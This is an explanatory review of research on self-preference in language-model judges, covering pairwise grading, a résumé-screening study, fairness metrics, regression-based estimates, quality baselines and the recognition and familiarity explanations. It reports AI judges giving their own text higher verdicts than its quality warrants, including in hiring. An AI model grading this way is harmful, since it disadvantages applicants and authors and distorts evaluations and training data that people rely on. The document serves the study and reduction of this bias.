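# Reducing self-preference in language-model graders with content-focused instructions and votes from smaller models

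## How language models grade text and come to favour their own

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and answer questions. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used LLMs to grade text. An LLM used this way, called an LLM judge, scores texts or chooses the better of two. The texts may come from people, other models or the judge itself. LLM judges tend to rate their own text higher than its quality warrants.

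Much of the appeal of LLM judges is their low cost. Human experts give the most trusted assessments, but they are slow and expensive, and do not always agree. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference answer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such counts work poorly for stories or instructional writing. Two good stories may have hardly a phrase in common. An LLM judge can grade a text without a reference answer.

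Developers conventionally use judges to compare models, for example by collecting answers from a new chatbot and an old one and having a judge pick the better ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critical examination of the practice, cites an earlier survey for two other uses, improving models and constructing data, both of which make the judge part of training. Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked, and a judge can mark them far more cheaply than people can. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, describe judges that label answers for helpfulness and filter training material, as well as methods in which a model evaluates its own judgments and then learns from the result.

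Outside the laboratories, employers use LLMs to screen and rank job applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) also mentions their use in content moderation, peer review at scientific conferences, and education. Their use in marking student work is less well documented. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on extracting arguments from American court decisions, lists education among the fields that use LLM judges, but neither paper studies how LLMs perform there.

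### A pairwise comparison, step by step

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and names the better one. A judge can also give a single text a mark from 1 to 10, or put a longer list in order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. They note that single marks avoid this growth, but can miss small differences between two texts and may shift when the evaluator changes judges. Gu and colleagues add that LLM judges agree with people more closely when they compare pairs than when they give marks.

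Xu and colleagues needed only two messages to have a model compare a pair of résumés. The first is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator gives the model before any particular task. It tells the model to act as a résumé screener, select the stronger of two candidates on relevance, skills and experience, and reply only with "A" or "B". The second message supplies the two texts under the headings "Resume A" and "Resume B" and asks which is stronger. A script records the model's letter, looks up which text it refers to, and moves on to the next pair.

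Zheng and colleagues used a longer prompt for chatbot answers. It lists qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), requires a short explanation before the verdict, and allows a third letter, "C", for a tie. The tie option affects what the tally can show, because a judge that must answer "A" or "B" has to choose even between two texts of equal merit, and a slight preference unrelated to merit can then decide the verdict.

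Gu and colleagues put the general procedure into a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to be graded, C is the context (mainly the prompt), and ⊕ joins the two into one input. P is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of that input, and E is the resulting evaluation. In the résumé case, E is the letter the model produces when given the prompt and both texts. The procedure doesn't confine the model to the criteria in the prompt. Any feature of the two texts that makes "A" more probable than "B" counts towards A, whether or not an employer would value it.

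### Favouring one's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. Suppose a local newspaper wants one-sentence summaries of its articles. A reporter writes, "The council voted 7–5 on Tuesday to close the Hill Road pool in March because repairs would cost £2 million." A language model writes, "In a closely divided 7–5 vote on Tuesday, the council opted to close the Hill Road pool in March, citing a £2 million repair bill." The newspaper collects a hundred such pairs, each with the same facts in both sentences, and shows them to readers without saying who wrote which. The readers choose the model's sentence 50 times. When the same model judges the pairs, it chooses its own sentence 80 times. The 30 extra choices are a sign of self-preference. If the readers had also chosen the model's sentence 80 times, the model's choices would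 not suggest self-preference, because its summaries might simply be better.

Researchers usually call who or what wrote a text, whether a person, the judge itself or another model, its provenance. Provenance should not affect the grade, but a judge can respond to it even if nobody reveals it. Some judges respond to labels, which are easy to remove. Gu and colleagues describe judges that give higher marks to an answer when it carries the name "gpt-4", and recommend anonymous evaluation for that reason. A judge can also respond to the wording of the text, which stays the same when a label is removed. In the pool example, the judge sees no names, but the two sentences still differ in rhythm and vocabulary.

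An occasional wrong verdict would be a lesser worry, since errors that fall at random on both sides tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Self-preference pushes every time in the same direction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) therefore singles it out among the known judge biases as one that can directly compromise the validity of an evaluation. How much harm follows depends on who shares the model:

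- On a leaderboard, a judge that is also a contestant can lift its own rank.
- In training, a judge that picks the better answer for preference data can pass its own habits of phrasing on to the next model, and the developer will read the result as an improvement.
- In hiring, the benefit goes to applicants who happen to have polished their résumés with the same model that the employer uses for screening. An equally qualified applicant who wrote without help, or who used a different product, loses ground for a reason that neither side can see. Xu and colleagues tested this case with pairs of résumé summaries that described the same candidate.

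Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. A model family is the set of models from one developer's line, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, which usually come in several sizes and share much of their design and training. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families make 9,312 comparisons of answers from the same four families, with no judge grading its own output. Answers from each family still did better with that family's judge than with the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Replacing a judge with a smaller model from the same family therefore may not remove the problem. The average advantage was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots. Awuni and colleagues offer this only as a comparison of scale and did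 not re-rank the chatbots, but an advantage of that size could change the order of closely ranked models.

One way to deal with an unreliable judge is to use a panel, which combines the verdicts of several judges, often by majority vote. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from separate families, partly because the panel was more than seven times cheaper to run.

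### Position, length and style

Self-preference is one of several biases in LLM judges, and some of the others can be mistaken for it or hide it. A judge with position bias favours the text in the first slot, or the one in the second, regardless of content. A judge with length bias favours texts of a certain length, usually the longer one. A judge with style bias favours certain kinds of presentation, such as emoji, tidy formatting or a cheerful tone, whether or not the content is sound.

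Evaluators can easily correct for position bias by running each comparison twice with the texts in opposite order and counting a win only if the same text wins both times, or by randomising the order so that neither author gains on average. Length and style are harder to correct for because they are part of the text. A model that usually writes long answers with many bullet points, and prefers such answers as a judge, will often pick its own work. It would pick another author's work just as often if that author wrote the same way. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the number of wins alone whether a judge is responding to a general style or to something peculiar to its own writing.

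### How the bias got its first name

Zheng and colleagues ran into this difficulty in 2023, in the study that made LLM judges a standard tool. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and compared the verdicts of LLM judges with those of 58 human graders, most of them graduate students. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human graders on 85 per cent of first-round answers, while the human graders agreed with one another on 81 per cent. This high agreement does not rule out self-preference, because only five of the 15 possible pairings of chatbots include an answer by GPT-4. It could favour its own answers in those five and still agree well with people overall.

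Zheng and colleagues also looked for biases and could build a clean test for two of them. To test for position bias, they used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each question, then asked each judge for a verdict in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24 per cent. The test was hard, since even a person might struggle to tell the answers apart. But the default prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid position bias, and all three judges showed it anyway, which suggests that forbidding a bias may not be enough to remove it.

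The test for length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list, each padded with a reworded copy of that list that added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

The third bias is that LLM judges may favour answers they generated themselves. Zheng and colleagues called this "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology, and much of the later literature calls it self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than the human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. But both judges also favoured some other models more than people did, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to determine whether the bias existed.

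Self-preference is harder to test for than a bias toward an answer's position or length. An evaluator can swap the order of two answers without changing a word, or pad an answer without adding content. But as Zheng and colleagues observed, it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style while keeping its quality exactly the same. Without two such versions to compare, an evaluator cannot tell whether a judge favours an answer for its author or its quality, and more data alone would not have solved this. Later researchers had to find other ways to hold quality constant before they could measure self-preference or reduce it.

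Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing self-preference without retraining a model. The first adds an instruction to the prompt to ignore where a text came from and assess only the quality of its content. The second is majority voting, in which two smaller models that show little self-preference join the original judge and can together outvote it.

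## Separating self-preference from a preference for better text

Xu and colleagues used two measures adapted from research on algorithmic fairness to distinguish a biased judge from one that simply writes better than the applicants.

Statistical parity is the raw preference gap, meaning the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own text minus the share in which it picks the other one:

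P(picked | the judge wrote it) − P(picked | someone else wrote it)

If the judge picks its own text in 80 of 100 pairs, the gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. This calculation does not account for quality, so a fair judge that wrote better than every applicant would have a gap of 1, the same as a judge that always picked its own text regardless of quality.

Equal opportunity measures the gap in how a grader treats texts of equal quality. In lending, for example, a bank meets statistical parity if it approves the same share of applicants from two groups, and equal opportunity if it approves the same share of those in each group who would repay. Applying equal opportunity to résumés requires deciding which ones are equally good. Xu and colleagues used human raters for a small sample and a statistical model for the full set.

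### The résumé experiment

Xu and colleagues started with a public collection of 2,484 anonymised résumés from LiveCareer.com, a résumé-building site. Job seekers had written them before LLMs came into wide use. After discarding those without a usable summary, the researchers had 2,245 résumés in 24 occupational categories.

The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills, and differed only in the executive summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. Each model received a résumé without its summary and wrote a new one to replace the original. The prompt limited new summaries to between 30 and 80 words, roughly the middle half of the range for human-written summaries, so that a judge's preference for long answers would not decide the result. The order within each pair was random.

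Nine models both wrote and judged text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo, Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B, 3.2-3B and 3.2-1B, Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5-72B, and DeepSeek-V3. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024. Xu and colleagues argue that people will keep using LLMs both to write and to screen, regardless of the model version. That is reasonable, but the sizes of the gaps are specific to these models.

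Each judge compared its own version of a résumé with the human original. The six larger models picked their own version more than 96 per cent of the time, which gave each a raw gap above 92 per cent. The other three models had much smaller gaps.

To test whether the generated summaries were better, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 paid raters through Prolific and assigned three raters and 30 pairs to each of six kinds of comparison. The raters read the original résumé and two anonymous summaries, scored both for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, and chose the better one. Three of the comparisons paired a human summary with one by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA 3.3-70B. When the raters judged the human summary to be as good or better, each of these models still picked its own every time, an equal-opportunity gap of 100 per cent.

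That figure is less informative than it seems, because a judge that picks its own text in more than 96 of 100 pairs will do so almost every time in any small subset, whatever the raters thought of that text. The result does show that these judges and the raters disagreed about some summaries, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 30 pairs is a small sample.

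### From a regression coefficient to 82 per cent

For an estimate from all 2,245 pairs, Xu and colleagues used conditional logistic regression. Logistic regression estimates how much each feature of a text raises or lowers the odds of a particular outcome, here that the judge picks it. The conditional form compares only the two texts within a pair, so anything they have in common, such as the candidate's work history, drops out. In simplified form the model is:

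log-odds of being picked = β × own + style features + automatic scores

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the summary and 0 otherwise. The style features come from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that measures features such as text length, sentence length, pronouns, punctuation and emotional tone. The automatic scores are BLEU, ROUGE and two similar measures. All four compare the summary with the rest of the résumé. The regression gives each feature and score a separate weight.

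When two summaries match on every feature and score, those terms cancel and only β is left. The judge then picks its own summary with probability e^β/(1+e^β) and the other with probability 1/(1+e^β). The difference is the preference gap at equal measured quality:

gap = e^β/(1+e^β) − 1/(1+e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, and e^2.305 is about 10.02. When two summaries match on all the measured features, GPT-4o would therefore pick its own with probability 10.02/11.02, or 0.91, and the human one with probability 0.09, a gap of 0.82. The standard error of β is 0.166, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.76 to 0.87 for the gap.

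GPT-4o picks its own summary over the human one in 91 of 100 comparisons, and an even-handed judge would pick it in 50. Only relative to that judge is it correct to say that GPT-4o picks its own summary "82 per cent more" often. The phrase "82 per cent self-preference" can therefore be misread as the share of comparisons that GPT-4o's text wins, which is 91 per cent, or as how much likelier GPT-4o is to pick its own summary than the human one, when at 91 to 9 it is ten times as likely.

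Among the six larger models, the gap ranges from 67 per cent for GPT-4-turbo to 82 per cent for GPT-4o. It is 28 per cent for Mistral-7B and 12 per cent for LLaMA 3.2-3B, and LLaMA 3.2-1B shows no significant preference.

### What the quality controls miss

The regression can adjust only for the variables it includes, and word counts and punctuation are a rough guide to a summary's quality. In an example from the study's appendix, the human summary states that the candidate wants a customer service job and solves problems well. GPT-4-turbo's summary of the same résumé mentions a degree in African American Studies, fluency in English and Twi, and top customer satisfaction ratings. A recruiter could reasonably prefer GPT-4-turbo's summary. BLEU and similar metrics capture part of this advantage, because a summary that repeats facts from the résumé overlaps with it more. Any advantage they miss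 ends up in β and looks like self-preference.

Controlling for sentence length and punctuation may also remove part of the bias that the regression is meant to measure, because a judge may favour its own text for those features.

The adjustment for length is also weak. Only the models had a word limit. GPT-4o-mini's summaries all had between 49 and 79 words, whereas a quarter of the human ones had 32 or fewer, a quarter had 84 or more, and the longest had 1,216. The 82 per cent gap therefore applies to closely matched summaries, and the data contain few such pairs. The larger judges also picked the human version in under 4 per cent of pairs, so the regression has fewer than 90 exceptions per judge from which to estimate how much length or tone matters.

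To answer the objection about added facts, Xu and colleagues had each model improve the wording of the human summary, keeping every claim and adding nothing, instead of writing a summary from scratch. They then repeated the comparisons and the regression. The table gives the coefficients from both versions, with the gap that the formula yields for each.

| Judge | β, new summary | Gap | β, revised summary | Gap |
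|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.305 | 82% | 1.065 | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 2.136 | 79% | 1.685 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 2.092 | 78% | 1.019 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.797 | 72% | 1.506 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.653 | 68% | 1.208 | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.616 | 67% | 1.498 | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.575 | 28% | 0.522 | 26% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 0.233 | 12% | 0.070 | 3% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −0.028 | −1% | −0.118 | −6% |

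The gap shrank by about two-fifths for GPT-4o and Qwen once the models could no longer choose what to put in the summary, but it hardly changed for GPT-4-turbo. All six larger judges still had a gap of 47 per cent or more, so a difference in facts cannot fully explain the gap.

Even this check does not hold quality constant, because the models had instructions to make the text clearer and more polished. If they succeeded, a fair judge should prefer the result. Some also seem to have gone beyond those instructions. In the appendix, which has one sample per model, LLaMA 3.3-70B changed a motivation to maintain customer satisfaction into "exceptional customer satisfaction", and LLaMA 3.2-1B credited the candidate with driving business growth. GPT-4o's revision stayed close to the original.

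### Choosing between two models' summaries

When capable LLMs write both summaries, the general advantage of machine polish mostly cancels out. Xu and colleagues made such comparisons with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B and found weaker, mixed results.

Before any adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summary in 84 per cent of pairs with LLaMA and 64 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o. GPT-4o picked its own in 73 per cent of pairs with LLaMA but only 31 per cent of pairs with DeepSeek-V3. After the regression adjusted for style and the automatic scores, only DeepSeek-V3 still significantly favoured its own summaries, by about 12 per cent over GPT-4o's and 16 per cent over LLaMA's. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by about 18 per cent, and LLaMA had no significant preference.

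The pattern was different for polished summaries. GPT-4o preferred both rivals' revisions to its own, and both rivals also ranked GPT-4o's revisions lower. If each judge had favoured its own text, they would have disagreed about who wrote best. Their agreement suggests that they were responding to something in the text that all three liked or disliked.

The human ratings add little to these comparisons. Xu and colleagues report an equal-opportunity gap of 12.9 per cent for LLaMA over GPT-4o, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.4 to 13.4. With 30 pairs, the standard error of such a gap would ordinarily be around 18 percentage points, so the reported interval cannot include the uncertainty from sampling résumés. For DeepSeek-V3 against LLaMA, the interval runs from −22 to 39 per cent, which includes zero.

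### A simulated shortlist

Employers usually draw up a shortlist from many applicants, so Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. In each run, they took five candidates from one occupation and gave the judge two summaries of each, one written by a human and one by the judge itself. The judge had to pick four of the ten summaries. An unbiased judge would on average pick two human-written summaries and two of its own. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times in each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B as judges.

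On average across the three judges, candidates whose summary the judge had written were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the automobile trade. Xu and colleagues do not give the formula behind these percentages. Candidates with the judge's summaries took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places if the percentages are ordinary relative likelihoods, or about 2.5 to 3.2 if they are gaps like the 82 per cent above.

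The relative reading would make the effect much milder than 91 picks in 100. That would not be surprising, since a shortlist also compares different people, and a strong candidate can make the list despite a plain summary. But the simulated pool is odd because each candidate appears twice and can take two places on the shortlist. The simulation shows that the bias can carry over from pairs to shortlists, but its percentages are less useful as a forecast for a real employer.

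### Figures that changed between versions

Xu and colleagues first published the work as a two-page abstract at AIES 2025, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They reported self-preference rates of 68 to 92 per cent and said that simple countermeasures reduced the bias by over 60 per cent. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they reported rates of 67 to 82 per cent and reductions of more than 50 per cent "in many cases", and added the shortlisting results.

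The revision's numbers are also inconsistent. Its main regression table has a β of 2.709 for GPT-4o, which gives a gap of 88 per cent, and the accompanying text reports a range of 68 to 88. The β of 2.305, which matches the 82 per cent in the abstract, comes from an appendix table that lists the same controls. Elsewhere the text gives GPT-4o's bias before any countermeasure as 92 per cent, but the table next to it has 88. In every version, the gap for the larger models is about two-thirds or more. The differences matter more for the countermeasures, because a relative reduction is the fall in the gap divided by the gap before the countermeasure.

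### Comparing the judge with other judges

Researchers can ask other judges which text is better instead of approximating quality with style features. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract those judges' verdicts from those of the judge under test. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. Their gold judges are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, three LLMs from outside the families under test.

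The derivation resembles the regression above. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b the judge's extra liking for its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = e^x/(1+e^x). An unbiased judge picks it with probability σ(δ). Averaged over all the questions,

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

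A positive DBG score means that the judge gives its own answers more wins than the gold judges do. The score is on a different scale from the preference gap. With two equally good texts (δ = 0) and GPT-4o's b of 2.305, the DBG score would be 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, half the preference gap of 0.82.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons shows why the subtraction matters. The gold judges gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers 54.5 per cent of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Qwen gave its own answers 52.3 per cent and Llama gave them 50.0 per cent. Comparing only the two models' gradings would suggest slight self-preference by Qwen, but relative to the gold judges, Qwen if anything slightly underrated its own answers.

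To test the gold judges, Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The people gave the larger model 63 per cent of the wins and the gold judges gave it 66 per cent, but the people and the gold judges agreed on the winner in only 74 pairs. The score also misses any preference shared by all the LLMs, including the gold judges, because the subtraction cancels it out.

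On this measure, larger models were less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a DBG score of 2.1 per cent and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a score of 41.7 per cent. But in the résumé experiment, larger models had larger preference gaps. A judge that can barely tell good text from bad could produce both results. Suppose it picks at random, so its own answers win half the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8 per cent of the time, its DBG score is 42 per cent, which looks like extreme self-preference. In the résumé test, picking at random gives a preference gap of zero, which looks like fairness. LLaMA 3.2-1B fits this description, because authorship and style together barely predict which résumé it picks. It is also one of the two small models that Xu and colleagues later add as voters.

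### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

A judge can therefore pick its own bad answer without self-preference. It may be unable to tell which answer is right, which would also explain why it got the question wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) devised a control for this, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

The method starts with tasks where an independent standard decides which answer is better. The judge's bias is the rate at which it picks its own answer minus the rate at which its answer is better. Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60 of 100 questions. It picks its own answer on 55 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40, for a total of 75. Its bias is 75 minus 60, or 15 percentage points. This equals the 20 times it picked its own answer when it was worse, minus the 5 times it failed to pick its own answer when it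 was better. Only those 20 picks can be harmful self-preference.

To see how much of that credit has to do with authorship, Roytburg and colleagues go back to the questions where the judge's answer was worse. They replace it with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and have the judge compare again. Let s(own) be the probability that the judge assigns to picking its own inferior answer, and s(other) the probability that it assigns to picking the substitute:

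Δs = s(own) − s(other)

If the judge merely has trouble recognizing bad answers, it should mistake both answers for good ones equally often, and Δs should average zero. A positive average means that the judge gives its own bad answers more credit than other models' bad answers.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, applying the baseline to 37,448 queries with 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51 per cent of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference measured by the older methods.

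One of the four papers was *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Chen, Wei and colleagues. As Roytburg and colleagues describe it, that study used mathematics problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions so that a program could check the answers without a human or LLM judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues could then separate cases where a model rightly preferred its own correct answer from harmful cases where it preferred its own wrong answer. Their method controls for answer quality, but not for the judge's confusion on questions it cannot solve.

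Adding the baseline changed the results substantially. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B assigned its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6 per cent, but it assigned other models' wrong answers 5.1 points more, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. Qwen2.5-72B assigned its own wrong answers 54.1 per cent, which was still 20.0 points more than it assigned other models' wrong answers. That excess comes from only 20 questions, however, because strong models make few mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points, based on 58 questions.

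Chen, Wei and colleagues also reported that judges show less self-preference when they reason step by step before giving a verdict. Using the baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found that this reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges but not others, and tended to increase it in Qwen models.

Of these tasks, news summarisation is the closest to résumé writing, and the excess there was negative. GPT-4 assigned its own weaker summaries a probability of 49.2 per cent on one dataset and 47.2 per cent on another, but it assigned other models' weaker summaries about 18 and 23 points more. These results deserve some caution because an LLM, GPT-5.2, judged which summary was weaker.

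The substitute answers are also imperfect matches, because two answers can lose to the same rival and still differ in quality, especially in open-ended writing. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matches, using only substitutes with the same wrong answer or only models of similar ability, and found consistent results with more statistical noise. If a substitute comes from the judge's own model family, a family-wide preference would also raise s(other), so the baseline would understate the bias.

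The same replacement would be easy to make with résumés by having GPT-4o compare each human summary with one by DeepSeek-V3 instead of one of its own. Xu and colleagues did not include such pairs, because one of the two texts in their design always comes from the judge. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's summaries over its own in 69 per cent of comparisons, so it may well prefer them to human-written ones too. If it picked them over human summaries about 91 per cent of the time, most of its 82 per cent gap would be a preference for LLM prose in general. Applicants who write without an LLM would be equally disadvantaged, but adding other LLMs with that preference to a panel would not correct this.

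## Recognising authorship or liking familiar text: two explanations

Xu and colleagues justified both of their countermeasures by the claim that judges favour text they recognise as their own. If that is right, an instruction can ask the judge to disregard what it has recognised, and a model that wrote neither text has nothing to recognise. The claim has three parts:

1. A model can tell its own text from text by others.
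2. It does so while grading, even though nobody has asked who wrote what.
3. Identifying the text as its own makes the model prefer it.

A model might be able to identify its own text in a test but not use that ability when it grades. A rival explanation, which doesn't require the model to recognise its own text, is that judges favour any text that is predictable to them, as their own text usually is.

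### Asking models which summary they wrote

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed the self-recognition explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person. They asked the model in one prompt which summary it had written, and in a separate prompt which it preferred. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders, so a model that cannot tell the two apart scores 0.5.

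GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognising its own summaries on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, at 0.71 and 0.91. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries too, but by a smaller margin, choosing them over GPT-3.5's in 57 per cent of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63 per cent.

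How well a model recognises its own text depends heavily on the test. When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it put the probability at about 4 per cent for its own summaries and about 20 per cent for Llama 2's. Panickssery and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with short fables, in which GPT-4 identified its own less than half the time. Some models can identify their own text in some settings, mostly when they have another text to compare it with. LLM judges often do, since a pairwise comparison includes two texts.

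### Training models to recognise themselves

To find out whether recognition affects preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training each model further on examples of identifying which of two summaries it had written. They did not train the models to prefer either summary, but the models' preference for their own summaries changed along with their ability to recognise them. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores.

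| Extra training for GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 XSUM examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN articles | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Picking the longer summary, CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
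| Picking the one with more vowels, CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The recognition and preference scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The effect carried over from one news collection to the other, so the models had not just memorised features of one set of summaries. Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the training had simply made the models write better summaries, but on average judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training.

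The last two rows come from control tasks unrelated to authorship. Their scores lie on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning itself did not create the correlation. But a model fine-tuned on hundreds of examples may keep answering the question it was trained on, even when the prompt changes. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer CNN summary lowered its recognition score to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19, and the prompts for length, recognition and preference have nearly identical wording and all require a "1" or a "2". If the model is repeating its trained answer, one trained on recognition would give its recognition answer to the preference question too. That would produce a straight line even if recognition had no effect on how an ordinary judge grades.

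Results for individual pairs, before any fine-tuning, avoid this problem. Panickssery and colleagues compared a model's confidence that it wrote a summary with its confidence that the summary was better, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-3.5, τ was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. For Llama 2 it was higher, at 0.73 and 0.50, although Llama 2 could not recognise its own summaries. Some feature of the summaries other than their actual authorship evidently led Llama 2 both to identify them as its own and to prefer them.

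Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Proving this would have required tools that did not yet exist for examining a model's internal workings. They also leave open whether a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises that text. To test this, they suggest rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference falls.

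### Familiar text and perplexity

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) argue that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity. As a language model reads a text, it gives each word a probability based on the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

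perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a sentence begins "The council voted to" and continues "close the town's pool", and a model assigns those last four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. For "shut the town's baths", the probabilities might be 1/64, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, which gives a product of 1/4,096 and a perplexity of 8. The two phrases mean much the same, but the first is more familiar to this model. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of words, keeps a text from scoring high just because it is long.

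A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that gives higher scores to predictable wording would therefore favour its own text even without identifying the author.

Wataoka and colleagues began by measuring self-preference in eight models, using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two chatbots. They took the person's choice as the standard of quality. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5 per cent) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.5 per cent) when they preferred the other one. The difference between those rates, 0.52, is called an equal-opportunity gap.

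For six of the models, the researchers could calculate the perplexity of both answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Four models (Koala, an OpenAssistant model and two versions of Vicuna) favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges picked their own answers about as often as they picked other models' answers. If recognising their own answers had made the judges favour them further, they should have picked them more often.

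This is good evidence for familiarity in those four models, but Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference. Familiarity also does not always lead to self-preference. The OpenAssistant model had lower perplexity for its own answers and favoured low perplexity, yet it slightly underrated its own answers compared with human judgements. The analysis is also observational. Predictable text may be more conventional or more clearly organised, and a judge may favour it for those qualities. To show that perplexity itself matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else about the text the same.

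The two explanations are also hard to separate because recognition may depend on familiarity. Many programs that detect machine-written text use perplexity, and a model asked which text it wrote may respond to the same property. Familiarity would then cause both the claim of authorship and the preference, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Awuni and colleagues also mention familiarity and likelihood as possible explanations for why judges favour related models.

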